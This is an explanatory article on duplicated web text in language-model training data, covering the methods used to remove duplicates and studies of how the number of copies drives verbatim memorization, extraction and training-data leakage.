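# Duplicated training data: its effects on memorization, leakage and generalization in language models

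## What duplicated data and memorization are

Duplicated training data is text that appears more than once in the data used to train a language model. Most of that text comes from the web, where the same licence, agency news story or cookie warning can appear on thousands of sites. One sentence appears more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. A model is more likely to reproduce a passage word for word if its training data contained many copies of it, which is a problem when the passage is private or under copyright. Training on repeated text also uses computing time that could be spent on new text. Developers therefore find and delete most repeats, a step known as deduplication, and then add some back.

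### How a model learns from text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, a program runs the model over a text and checks, at each position, how much probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The average penalty over the whole text is the loss:

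loss(x) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here x is the text, T is its length in tokens, and p comes from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The program then works out the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the other way. This makes the text slightly more probable. Each later copy in the data produces another step that raises the text's probability again, and over one pass through the data, a text with ten copies counts ten times in the total loss. The steps get smaller once the model gives every token of a passage a probability close to 1, because hardly any loss remains to reduce, but by then the model can reproduce the passage.

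Language models are trained in stages of very unequal size. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe these stages for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining, the first stage, covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and encyclopedia text. Midtraining covered 100 billion tokens, with a larger share of mathematics, code and question-answering. A short stage on long documents followed. The last stage was post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant by training it on sample answers, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, then with rewards for its own attempts. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses the term for any intermediate phase, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning.

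### Where the repeats come from

The usual source of training text is Common Crawl, a public archive of the web released in periodic snapshots. Ettinger and colleagues started from 104 of them. After they filtered out spam, very short pages and languages other than English, 38.7 billion documents remained, and 67% of those were exact copies of others in the pool. They attribute the copies to repeated crawls of the same sites, near-copies of a document on several pages, and boilerplate. In *CCNet* (2019), an early pipeline for cleaning the same archive, repeated paragraphs made up 70% of the text in a snapshot, including navigation menus, cookie warnings and contact details. The 67% figure is for whole documents across many snapshots, while the 70% figure is for paragraphs within a single snapshot.

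*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) also lists licences, plagiarism and template pages on which only a name changes as sources of duplication. Quotation is another source, and is harder to clean up because the rest of the document is original. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a recent *Hunger Games* novel, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven". In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had to remove such quotations before they could treat the novel as text that a model had never trained on.

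Other repetition is deliberate. An epoch is one full pass over a dataset, so training for several epochs repeats every document. According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), developers have used up the high-quality public text, so they must train for multiple epochs. They can also repeat selected parts of the data, which is called upsampling. The Olmo 3 team had 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and trained on 152 billion, so it used the average page about four and a half times. It used code about three times. For general web pages, the team capped repetition at seven copies and reserved the extra copies for the pages its quality classifier rated highest.

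The number of copies a document has on the web can help decide how many times to include it in training. Ettinger and colleagues describe a high count as a weak sign of quality, presumably because people copy what they find useful. *FineWeb2* (2025) calls putting copies back on this basis "rehydration", and describes an earlier scheme that included a document three times if it had two to five duplicates and ten times if it had over a thousand. The number of copies in training, which is what affects the model, can therefore be quite different from the number on the web.

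### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

Suppose a library's website has the sentence "The reading room closes at six on Fridays." A token-for-token copy in a town guide is an exact duplicate. Last year's notice, "The reading room closes at five on Fridays," is a near duplicate because it differs by a small edit. A semantic duplicate has the same meaning in different words, such as "On Fridays, readers have to leave by 6 p.m." or a French translation of the original sentence.

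Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that whether a semantic duplicate counts as a copy depends on the model. They translated 1,000 educational web texts into Chinese, French and German, and measured how closely the gradient for each text lined up with the gradient for each translation. In weak models, a text and its translation often pushed the weights in directions no more similar than those of two unrelated English texts, but in more capable models the directions were consistently closer. The same dataset can therefore hold more effective repetition for a strong model than for a weak one. These results concern the direction of the updates and don't show that a French translation helps a model recite the English original.

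### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI's models had memorized its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the models into producing them. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, wrote their essay partly because the two sides were using the same word for different things. They separate three terms:

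- Memorization is a property of the model. A model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model, by any means.
- Regurgitation is an event. The model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted one.
- Extraction is regurgitation on purpose, where the user prompts the model in order to get the copy.

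On this account, memorization happens during training, and a prompt can only bring out what the model has already memorized. Blocking certain outputs reduces regurgitation, but the memorized text stays in the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this, with reservations, to Google Books, which stores every page of a scanned book but never shows some of them to searchers. They do not count new combinations of learned material as memorization. For example, an image model that draws Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford has not memorized that picture, because no such picture was in its training data.

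Machine-learning researchers use "extraction" a little more loosely, to mean getting a model to output memorized text, usually by supplying the words that came before it. Verbatim memorization, the strict case, means the model can reproduce the text word for word. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) consider this definition too narrow, because a filter that blocked every exact match still let training data leak in slightly altered form.

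Membership inference tries only to judge, from a model's outputs or probabilities, whether a given text was in its training data. Successful extraction shows that the text was in the data, but a failed attempt leaves the question open, because models memorize only some of their training data and a given prompt elicits only some of what they memorized.

### How researchers measure memorization

In the usual test, a researcher prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data. The model generates the next 50 by greedy decoding, which means picking the most likely token at each step. If these match the original exactly, the passage counts as extracted. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues write in *How much more extraction risk do we find* that 50 tokens is about the shortest output the field accepts as evidence.

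Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, but chatbots usually sample, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore compute the probability q that the model produces the exact original, which is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens. A user who tries n times gets the passage at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The near-verbatim versions of both tests also accept outputs that differ from the original by a few tokens.

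An invented example shows how the tests can give different results. Suppose the library also has a 100-token notice ending "return all maps to the front counter", and a model trained on it. Prompted with the first half, the model assigns the highest probability to the correct token at each of the next 49 positions, and the chance of sampling all 49 correctly is 50%. At the final position, it assigns 60% to "desk" and 40% to "counter".

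| Test | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim, greedy | The greedy output equals the original | Not extracted: the output ends in "desk" |
| Near-verbatim, greedy | The greedy output is within a few tokens of the original | Extracted: one token differs |
| Verbatim, probabilistic | The chance of the exact original | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| Near-verbatim, probabilistic | The chance of any output within a few tokens | At least 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 |

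By the standard test, this model has not memorized the notice, yet a user who tried 14 times would have more than a 95% chance of seeing the exact text. Real models behave this way too. For one passage in Pythia 12B, an open research model, Hayes and colleagues found that the correct token was the second most likely at just one position. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and never returned to the passage, while sampling produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

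The last row of the table is the hardest to compute because a 50-token text has over a trillion near-matches, even if only two tokens may change. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) follow only the most probable continuations, about 20 at a time, and add up the probabilities of those close enough to the original, which gives a guaranteed minimum for the total. With a cut-off of one chance in a thousand, they found that OLMo 2 32B, an earlier model in the Olmo series, could produce 1.42% of sampled Wikipedia passages verbatim and 2.57% near-verbatim.

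In all four tests, a model can match a text without having memorized it. If a model continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", it may just be using the most common placeholder name in English. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), who give this example in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, check whether a continuation is also likely after unrelated openings. They report that this is true of 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would label as memorized.

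Cooper and colleagues instead compare training text with similar text from after the model's training cutoff, which it can't have memorized. On Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B correctly continued 7.54% of training passages and 1.84% of newer passages for 10 tokens, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was ordinary predictability. At 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and almost zero. These results are in tension with those of Tiwari and colleagues, who found a much higher share of false alarms. Comparing with text from outside the training data seems more direct, and it supports the 50-token convention. It also separates what a model has memorized from what anyone could extract. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

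In principle, the cleanest definition is counterfactual memorization, which compares how well a model predicts a text when trained with it and when trained without it. This requires retraining for every text, and *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) cites the computation needed for such leave-one-out definitions as the reason researchers proposed alternatives, of which verbatim matching became the most popular. Duplicates make the measurement harder, because a researcher first has to find and remove every copy of a passage. If nine copies stay in the data, removing the tenth changes very little, and the score is near zero even though the model may be able to reproduce the passage word for word.

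### Why memorization is not the opposite of generalization

Generalization means applying what a model learned in training to inputs that were not in the training data. Language models also need to memorize, because some facts, such as the date of a particular treaty, can't be derived from rules of grammar or logic. Textbook learning theory long treated memorization as a sign that a model had fitted the noise in its examples and missed the pattern. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) starts instead from the premise that many realistic tasks require both. The survey *SoK* (2023) points out that memorizing text and memorizing facts overlap, since a model that has memorized a sentence stating a fact has also, in a crude form, memorized the fact.

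*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gives a theoretical reason why a learner may need to memorize. Real data has a long tail of rare cases, each with perhaps one example. A learner can't extract a pattern from one example, so its best option may be to remember that example and use it when something similar turns up. This reasoning supports memorizing text that appears once or a few times, but not a cookie warning that appears ten thousand times.

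There is some experimental evidence that memorization and generalization can coexist. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method with an adjustable level of memorization. In GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, raising that level substantially increased accuracy on questions from the training data, while accuracy on unseen questions stayed flat. The method was designed to have this effect, so the result shows only that heavy memorization need not harm performance on new text. Ordinary duplicates may still do harm, because they also take up training time that other text could have used.

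Three questions follow. The first is what leaks, meaning which repeated passages a model will recite and to whom. The second is how the harm extra copies do to performance compares with the benefit of repeating good text when it is scarce. The third is whether repeating texts that display certain values or conduct makes a model more inclined to act that way. There is little direct evidence on this third question.

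## How duplicates are found and removed

Every practical method of finding duplicates avoids comparing most pairs of documents. Checking every pair among the 38.7 billion web documents that went into Olmo 3 would take about 750 billion billion comparisons.

Exact copies of whole documents are easy to find. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number and always gives the same number for the same text. A program hashes each document, sorts the numbers and keeps one document for each number. Ettinger and colleagues used this method to find the exact copies that made up two-thirds of their pool. But changing one character changes the hash, so the method misses last year's version of a library notice. It also misses a cookie warning that appears on two otherwise different pages.

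### Exact substrings and suffix arrays

To find repeated passages inside documents, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used a suffix array. They join all the documents into one long sequence, take every suffix of it (the text from a given position to the end), and sort the suffixes alphabetically. For the word "banana" the sorted list is:

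a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana

Any string that occurs twice begins two suffixes, and sorting puts those suffixes next to each other. Here "ana" occurs twice, and it begins the second and third entries. A program can therefore find duplicates in one pass through the list, by comparing each entry only with the next and recording every pair that shares its first 50 tokens. The array stores only the suffixes' starting positions, but for the 350 gigabytes of C4 it still took up 1.5 terabytes. Building it took just under 12 hours on a single 96-core machine, which is very little computation compared with training a model.

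The 50-token threshold is deliberately cautious. Matches of fewer than 10 tokens are common in ordinary English. Lee and colleagues checked matches of 25 tokens by hand, found no accidental ones, and doubled that length to set the threshold.

Exact substring matching with suffix arrays finds duplicates that other methods miss. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a drop-down menu listing the months, which occurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl and could be identified only this way.

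Cutting a repeated passage out of a document can damage what remains. Lee and colleagues point out that credits and attributions often repeat across documents, so a program might delete the attribution and leave the content. The Olmo 3 team kept at least one occurrence of every repeated passage. It set its length threshold at 500 bytes and also deleted short pieces of text between two repeated passages. This removed 14% of the text left after the earlier stages.

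### Near duplicates and MinHash

For near duplicates, a program needs a measure of how similar two documents are. The usual one starts by breaking each document into overlapping sequences of five words, called 5-grams. If A and B are the sets of 5-grams in two documents, their Jaccard similarity is the number of 5-grams they share divided by the number that appear in either:

s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

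"The reading room closes at six on Fridays" has four 5-grams. Changing "six" to "five" alters three of them, so the two versions share one of their seven distinct 5-grams, a similarity of 0.14. In a 500-word page, changing one word lowers the similarity only to 0.98, and changing about 14 scattered words lowers it to 0.75. Pipelines usually aim to catch documents that are at least 75% or 80% similar, which is a strict threshold because it means fewer than 3% of the words have changed.

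MinHash, a technique from 1997, estimates this similarity without comparing the documents directly. A program hashes every 5-gram in a document and keeps only the smallest hash. In effect, the hash function shuffles all the 5-grams of both documents into a random order, and the documents have the same smallest hash if the first 5-gram in that order belongs to both. Every 5-gram in the union is equally likely to come first, so this happens with probability s. Repeating the process with many hash functions gives each document a list of numbers, called a signature, and the signatures of two documents match in about a fraction s of their positions.

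The program still has to find similar signatures without comparing every pair. It therefore cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and treats two documents as a match if they agree on every number in at least one band. The probability of a match follows in four steps:

- The documents agree on all r numbers in a given band with probability sʳ.
- They differ somewhere in that band with probability 1 − sʳ.
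- They differ somewhere in every one of the b bands with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.
- They agree on at least one whole band with probability 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

The program files each document under the value of each of its bands, so it can group documents that share a band value without comparing every pair.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8. At a similarity of 0.75, the chance of agreeing on one band is 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. The chance of failing on all 14 is about 0.90¹⁴, or 0.23, which leaves a 77% chance of a match. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20. The formula gives these probabilities for the two settings:

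| Similarity | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |

The second setting separates similar from dissimilar pairs much more sharply, but it needs 9,000 hashes per document, 80 times as many as the first. Penedo and colleagues accepted the first setting's extra errors near the threshold in order to compute fewer hashes.

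A pipeline can also remove false matches afterwards. Lee and colleagues treated MinHash matches as candidates and counted two texts as duplicates only if their true Jaccard similarity and their edit similarity both exceeded 0.8. To calculate edit similarity, they divided the number of token edits needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracted the result from one.

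Matches between documents can form chains. If A matches C and C matches B, Penedo and colleagues put all three in one cluster and keep one at random, even if A and B would not match each other. Clusters can get very large this way. Most of those that Lee and colleagues found in C4 were pairs, but one contained 250,933 pages. In *PUFFER*, Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026) avoid chaining because common boilerplate would link enormous numbers of documents.

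### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter uses fewer computing resources to check whether a passage has already appeared. It starts as a long row of bits, all set to zero. The program runs each passage through several hash functions, each picking out one bit. If any of those bits is still zero, the passage is new, so the program keeps it and sets those bits to one. If all the bits are already one, the program treats the passage as a duplicate.

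The filter stores no text, so it needs little memory. It never misses an exact repeat, but it sometimes flags a new passage as a duplicate because earlier passages happened to set all of the new one's bits. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which applies the method to sequences of 13 tokens, describes choosing the filter's size in advance to keep such errors rare. Yang and colleagues measured the error rate climbing once a corpus outgrew its filter.

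A basic Bloom filter finds only exact repeats. *LSHBloom* (2024) reports that one was used to remove repeated paragraphs from Dolma, an open corpus. It also describes a modified version from *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of building training data by training the same model on each result. This version can also catch near duplicates, because it checks the short token sequences within each paragraph and applies a threshold to paragraphs and whole documents. The DataComp-LM team tested it against a combination of MinHash and suffix arrays. With 7-billion-parameter models, the two methods led to average scores within 0.2 percentage points of each other across 22 tasks. The team chose the Bloom filter because it was easier to run on more than 10 terabytes of text.

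### Removal by meaning, and down-weighting

None of these methods finds semantic duplicates. A French translation, for example, shares almost no 5-grams with its English original. To catch the translation, a program needs an embedding model, which turns each document into a list of numbers (a vector) so that documents with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The program can then delete any document whose vector is too close to that of a document it has kept.

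There is little evidence that semantic deduplication helps. The DCLM team tested SemDedup on a web corpus built with the RefinedWeb recipe, which already includes ordinary deduplication. A model with about a billion parameters scored 27.1 on the 22 tasks with SemDedup and 27.5 without it. Selecting pages with a simple quality classifier instead gave 30.2. The team says it could not properly measure how much scores vary from run to run, so the small drop with SemDedup may be noise.

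Instead of deleting duplicates, a developer could keep all k copies of a document and multiply the loss on each by 1/k, so that together they count as one. However, this spends computing time on every copy. Keeping one copy and recording k takes less computation and lets the developer decide later how much the document should count. *FineWeb2* records the size of each cluster for this purpose.

The Olmo 3 team discarded the duplicate counts and repeated pages according to their quality scores. It divided its deduplicated web text into 24 topics with 20 quality levels each and set a repetition rate for each of the 480 groups. In one example, it drops the worst 40% of a topic and gives only the best 5% the maximum of seven copies. This seems the better use of repetition because the team can choose which text to repeat instead of relying on how often people happened to copy it.

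### What Lee and colleagues found

Much of the case for deduplication goes back to a study by Lee and colleagues, released in 2021 and formally published in 2022. They looked for duplicates in four English datasets: C4 (360 million web pages), RealNews (31 million news articles), LM1B (30 million single sentences from news commentary) and the English part of Wiki-40B (2.9 million Wikipedia pages).

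| Dataset | Training documents that are near duplicates | Training tokens inside an exact repeat of at least 50 tokens | Validation documents with a near duplicate in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% | 4.60% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% | 14.35% |
| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% | 4.92% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 2.76% | 0.72% |

LM1B has few exact repeats because 90% of its entries are shorter than 50 tokens. The duplicates found in C4 and RealNews remained after the creators of both datasets had tried to remove them. For RealNews, they had compared only the first 100 characters of each article, so they kept two copies of a Reuters story about motorcycles in Southeast Asia, one of which began with a photo caption. In C4, many of the remaining duplicates were pages generated from a template, such as flight advertisements in which only the cities and dates changed.

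The heavily repeated C4 passage mentioned earlier is 61 words of filler about wedding designs. Lee and colleagues counted 61,036 copies in the training set and another 61 in the validation set. It begins mid-sentence, presumably because the words before it vary from page to page. Those differences would have hidden the repetition from the C4 team, which compared whole paragraphs.

Lee and colleagues then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each: one on the original C4, one on C4 without near duplicates, and one on C4 without repeated substrings. They had each model generate 100,000 texts with no prompt and measured the share of tokens that fell inside a 50-token sequence copied from the training data.

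| Training data | Copied tokens after one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near duplicates removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated substrings removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Lee and colleagues report that models trained on deduplicated data produce about ten times less memorized output. The exact ratio ranges from 6 to 14, depending on the deduplication method and the number of epochs. They trained only one model of this size on each dataset, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

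In a second test, Lee and colleagues prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of real documents. When the document had duplicates in the training data, the model trained on the original C4 closely reproduced the true continuation more than 40% of the time. The other two models also copied more from documents that had duplicates in the original dataset than from unique ones. The researchers suggest that even stricter deduplication may be necessary to eliminate this difference.

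Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting new text, as measured by perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). On validation pages with no duplicates, the three models were about equal. The model trained on the original C4 did better only on validation pages that had copies in its training data, which doesn't show that it generalizes better. On Wikipedia text, removing repeated substrings lowered perplexity by almost 3 points, while random variation between smaller models was about 1 point. Lee and colleagues did not test tasks that depend on memorized facts, such as answering questions without looking anything up, and deduplication could conceivably hurt performance on those.

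Overlap between training and validation data is a separate problem because it makes published scores look too good. Transformer-XL, an older model trained on LM1B, had a perplexity of 21.77 on the official validation set. Its perplexity was 10.11 on sentences with a near duplicate in the training data and 23.58 on the rest. A developer who picks the model with the best validation score may therefore be picking the one that memorized the most.

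### What current open corpora do

More deduplication does not always produce a better model, as Penedo and colleagues found when they built FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. They expected more deduplication to be better, as the results above suggest, and began by running MinHash across all the snapshots, starting with the newest and working back. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and cut the total from 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. But a model trained on 350 billion of the remaining tokens was barely better than one trained on text with no deduplication, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb.

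To find out why, they took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had survived. They trained another on text the process had deleted from the same snapshot, after removing duplicates within that deleted text. The model trained on the deleted text did better. When they looked at the surviving text, they found more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. A likely explanation is that good pages stay online for years and turn up again in later crawls. Removing duplicates from the newest snapshot backwards deletes these pages from the older snapshots and leaves junk that appeared only once.

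Penedo and colleagues then ran MinHash on each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them matched one trained on RefinedWeb. They also tried four lighter ways of removing duplicates across snapshots, such as keeping one page per web address, but all four made the results worse. They hypothesize that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can make the results worse.

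This does not show that repeats across crawls are harmless. A page that stays online can appear in FineWeb dozens of times, but a model trained on 350 billion tokens out of 20 trillion will see only a few of those copies. Penedo and colleagues simulated sampling from 100 identical snapshots. A sample of a billion tokens contained almost no repeats, but in a sample of a trillion tokens, most documents appeared several times. A full training run would therefore involve far more repetition than their experiments did.

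The finding seems to be mostly about quality, since removing duplicates across all crawls left a worse mix of pages. The Olmo 3 team also removed duplicates across its whole collection, which left 9.7 billion documents, a quarter of the original number. Because it then selected and repeated pages by quality, it had less reason to keep accidental copies. *FineWeb2*, which covers many languages, removed duplicates across all crawls within each language. This generally improved the models, but the size of the improvement varied widely between languages and had no clear connection with how much text a language had.

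Combining corpora can bring duplicates back. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model whose training mix includes both DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. Both corpora come from Common Crawl. The developers of each had removed duplicates, but the OPEN-1B team did not check one against the other, so near duplicates remain between them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a single process that deduplicates all sources together. It removes exact copies by hashing, then uses MinHash to find candidate near duplicates and checks them by edit distance. From each matching pair, it keeps the document from the preferred source or the one of higher quality.

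Developers also keep adding new crawls, and deduplicating everything again each time takes a lot of computation. The system that Yang and colleagues built at the company Zyphra stores the MinHash band values of earlier documents in sorted lists on disk, so developers need to check a new crawl only against those lists. It uses 128 bytes per document, compared with about 6,500 for a standard in-memory index, and Zyphra has run it on more than 30 billion documents. The lists include dataset labels, so the company can remove a dataset, for instance after a licensing complaint, without rebuilding the whole index.

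### When a duplicate depends on the model

The experiments with translations by Kazdan and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that duplication depends on how capable the model is as well as on the text, which is all that the methods above consider. It also changes during training. Early on, the gradients mostly reflected surface features such as language and capitalization, and they couldn't be used to tell whether two texts had the same meaning. This became possible as training went on, and it took fewer steps in larger models. Two documents can therefore count as different at the start of training and as near copies by the end.

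Larger corpora also contain more of these pairs. Kazdan and colleagues computed embeddings for about 190 million educational web pages after ordinary duplicates had been removed. In samples of between 10,000 and 100 million pages, they measured the distance from each page to its nearest neighbour. If the pages were spread evenly, the average distance would shrink as the sample grew, following a power law. It roughly did so up to about a million pages, but beyond 10 million it shrank much faster. A test on a small sample would therefore underestimate how many near neighbours the full corpus contains.

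The same measurement on 44 million synthetic documents (text written by a language model) showed the departure from the trend at about a tenth of the corpus size. Developers who hope to replace scarce human text with synthetic text may therefore find that it becomes repetitive much sooner. However, documents with similar embeddings are not always duplicates. Two pages about photosynthesis, for example, may teach different things. All of these results also depend on one embedding model.

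Kazdan and colleagues combine the two effects in a formula for the effective sample size, the number of fully independent documents that would give an equally varied training signal:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of training documents, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of gradient variation that comes from meaning rather than wording. The formula assumes that all meanings are equally common and that documents with different meanings have unrelated gradients.

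Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents but only 20 million distinct meanings, an average of five versions of each. For a weak model with ρ = 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5, so the corpus is equivalent to about 67 million independent documents. For a stronger model with ρ = 0.6, the denominator is 4, and the same corpus is equivalent to 25 million. Adding more rewordings of the same 20 million meanings would help the stronger model very little, because its effective sample size cannot exceed K/ρ, or about 33 million.

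Researchers don't yet know whether semantic duplicates harm large models. Kazdan and colleagues had the compute to train only models with 34 million to 344 million parameters, which are too small to recognize most semantic duplicates. They therefore used exact repeats instead, sampling documents repeatedly from a limited pool, and found that a small pool harmed the larger models more. They call this a worst case, and it probably is, since a model can learn something from a reworded text that it can't learn from an identical copy. The DCLM team tested the removal of semantic duplicates more directly, using SemDedup, and found no benefit. But their model had only about a billion parameters, and Kazdan and colleagues' argument is mainly about much larger ones.

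## How the number of copies affects what a model can recite

Lee and colleagues found that removing duplicates cuts copied output roughly tenfold. Because they compared whole datasets, their experiment doesn't show how much each extra copy of a passage increases the chance that a model will recite it. Two studies from early 2022 answered that question by examining models that were already trained. More recent experiments insert passages into the training data a chosen number of times, which gives firmer evidence of the copies' effect.

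### Copies, model size and prompt length

Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested the GPT-Neo family, four open models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. All four had trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of books, web pages and code, so the researchers could count how often any passage occurred in the training data. Because a random sample would have contained hardly any heavily repeated passages, they used a suffix array to draw equal numbers from each range of copy counts, such as 1,000 passages that occurred 6 to 8 times and 1,000 that occurred 724 to 861 times. For the usual verbatim test, they prompted each model with all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it reproduced those 50 exactly.

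The share of passages that the models reproduced grew log-linearly with the number of copies:

share extracted ≈ a + b × log(copies)

Each doubling of the number of copies adds about the same number of percentage points to the share of passages a model reproduces. Model size and prompt length followed the same pattern. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 points, and the largest model reproduced 33% of the passages from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt. These percentages are high because the sample contains so much repeated text. In a uniformly random sample of 1,000-token passages, the largest model reproduced only 7%.

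A larger model might complete more passages only because it is better at guessing. To check, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. GPT-2's scores also did not rise with model size, so most of GPT-Neo's improvement with size seems to come from memorization.

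The effect of prompt length can depend on where the prompt begins. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models on book excerpts that each filled the context window, the stretch of text a model processes at once. A 50-token prompt from the start of an excerpt was often enough to trigger recitation, and lengthening that prompt made recall worse in the two smaller models. Longer prompts helped when they began later in the excerpt. This was probably the usual case for Carlini and colleagues, who drew passages from anywhere in the corpus.

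The exact percentages do not carry over to other model families. The 3-billion-parameter version of T5, a family of models trained to fill gaps in text, memorized 3.5% of sequences with 100 copies, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size. The OPT models were trained on a deduplicated corpus that partly overlaps the Pile, and even the 66-billion-parameter version reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. Careful deduplication might explain this, or many of the test passages may have been missing from OPT's training data. Carlini and colleagues could not tell which because they did not have that data.

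### Why ten copies can produce a thousand times as much output

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated a large amount of text from models without giving them a prompt, and counted how often 100-character passages from the training data appeared in it. The models had between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

A passage with ten copies in the training data turned up in the models' output about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one copy. If the models had drawn passages at random from their training data, it would have turned up only ten times as often. The relation is superlinear, meaning that a passage's frequency in the output grows faster than its number of copies. This held for every model tested, across different passage lengths and ways of sampling.

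Kandpal and colleagues do not settle the cause, but a likely explanation is that the probability of generating a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A passage of 100 characters is about 25 tokens. Suppose the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.60 after one copy and 0.79 after ten. The chance of producing all 25 tokens then rises about 1,000-fold, from 0.60²⁵ (about 3 in a million) to 0.79²⁵ (about 3 in a thousand), although the probability of each token rises by less than a third.

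The growth can be this steep only because models so rarely output single-copy passages. Kandpal and colleagues scaled their counts to an amount of output equal in size to the training data. In that much text, a model that drew passages at random from its training data would produce a single-copy passage once on average. The real models produced such passages far less often, giving most of their probability to new text instead. As copies accumulate, the output rate climbs from this low level towards the rate at which the passage occurs in the training data. If it reached that rate, further growth should be roughly linear.

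The superlinear and log-linear results are compatible because they describe different quantities. Carlini and colleagues measured the share of passages that a model completes when prompted, which cannot exceed 100%. Kandpal and colleagues measured how often a model generates a passage without a prompt, which can rise a thousandfold and still be low.

Repeating the whole dataset has a weaker effect than repeating one passage. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled the output of training passages, whatever their copy count. If output rises a thousandfold between one copy and ten, and each doubling multiplies it by the same factor, doubling the copies of a single passage would raise its output about eightfold. The difference may be because an extra epoch also repeats all the other text, so the passage's share of the training data stays the same.

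### Attacks on a model trained on deduplicated data

Kandpal and colleagues also tested how deduplication affects a two-step attack. The attacker first generates a large amount of text, then uses membership inference to pick out the parts that came from the training data. They ran the attack on two models trained by Lee and colleagues, one on the original C4 and one on C4 without repeated substrings, and generated a million samples from each.

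The model trained on the original data produced 1,427,212 distinct 400-character training passages, while the model trained on deduplicated data produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer. Deduplication therefore greatly weakens the first step.

An attacker would get much less copied text from a deduplicated model but, with the best scoring method, could recognize it almost as reliably. Kandpal and colleagues tested three scores for telling copied text from new text. They rated each by the probability that a copied passage scores higher than a new one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Deduplication lowered two of the ratings substantially, from 0.76 to 0.67 and from 0.86 to 0.68. The best score, which compares the model's predictions with those of another language model, fell only from a rating of 0.88 to 0.87.

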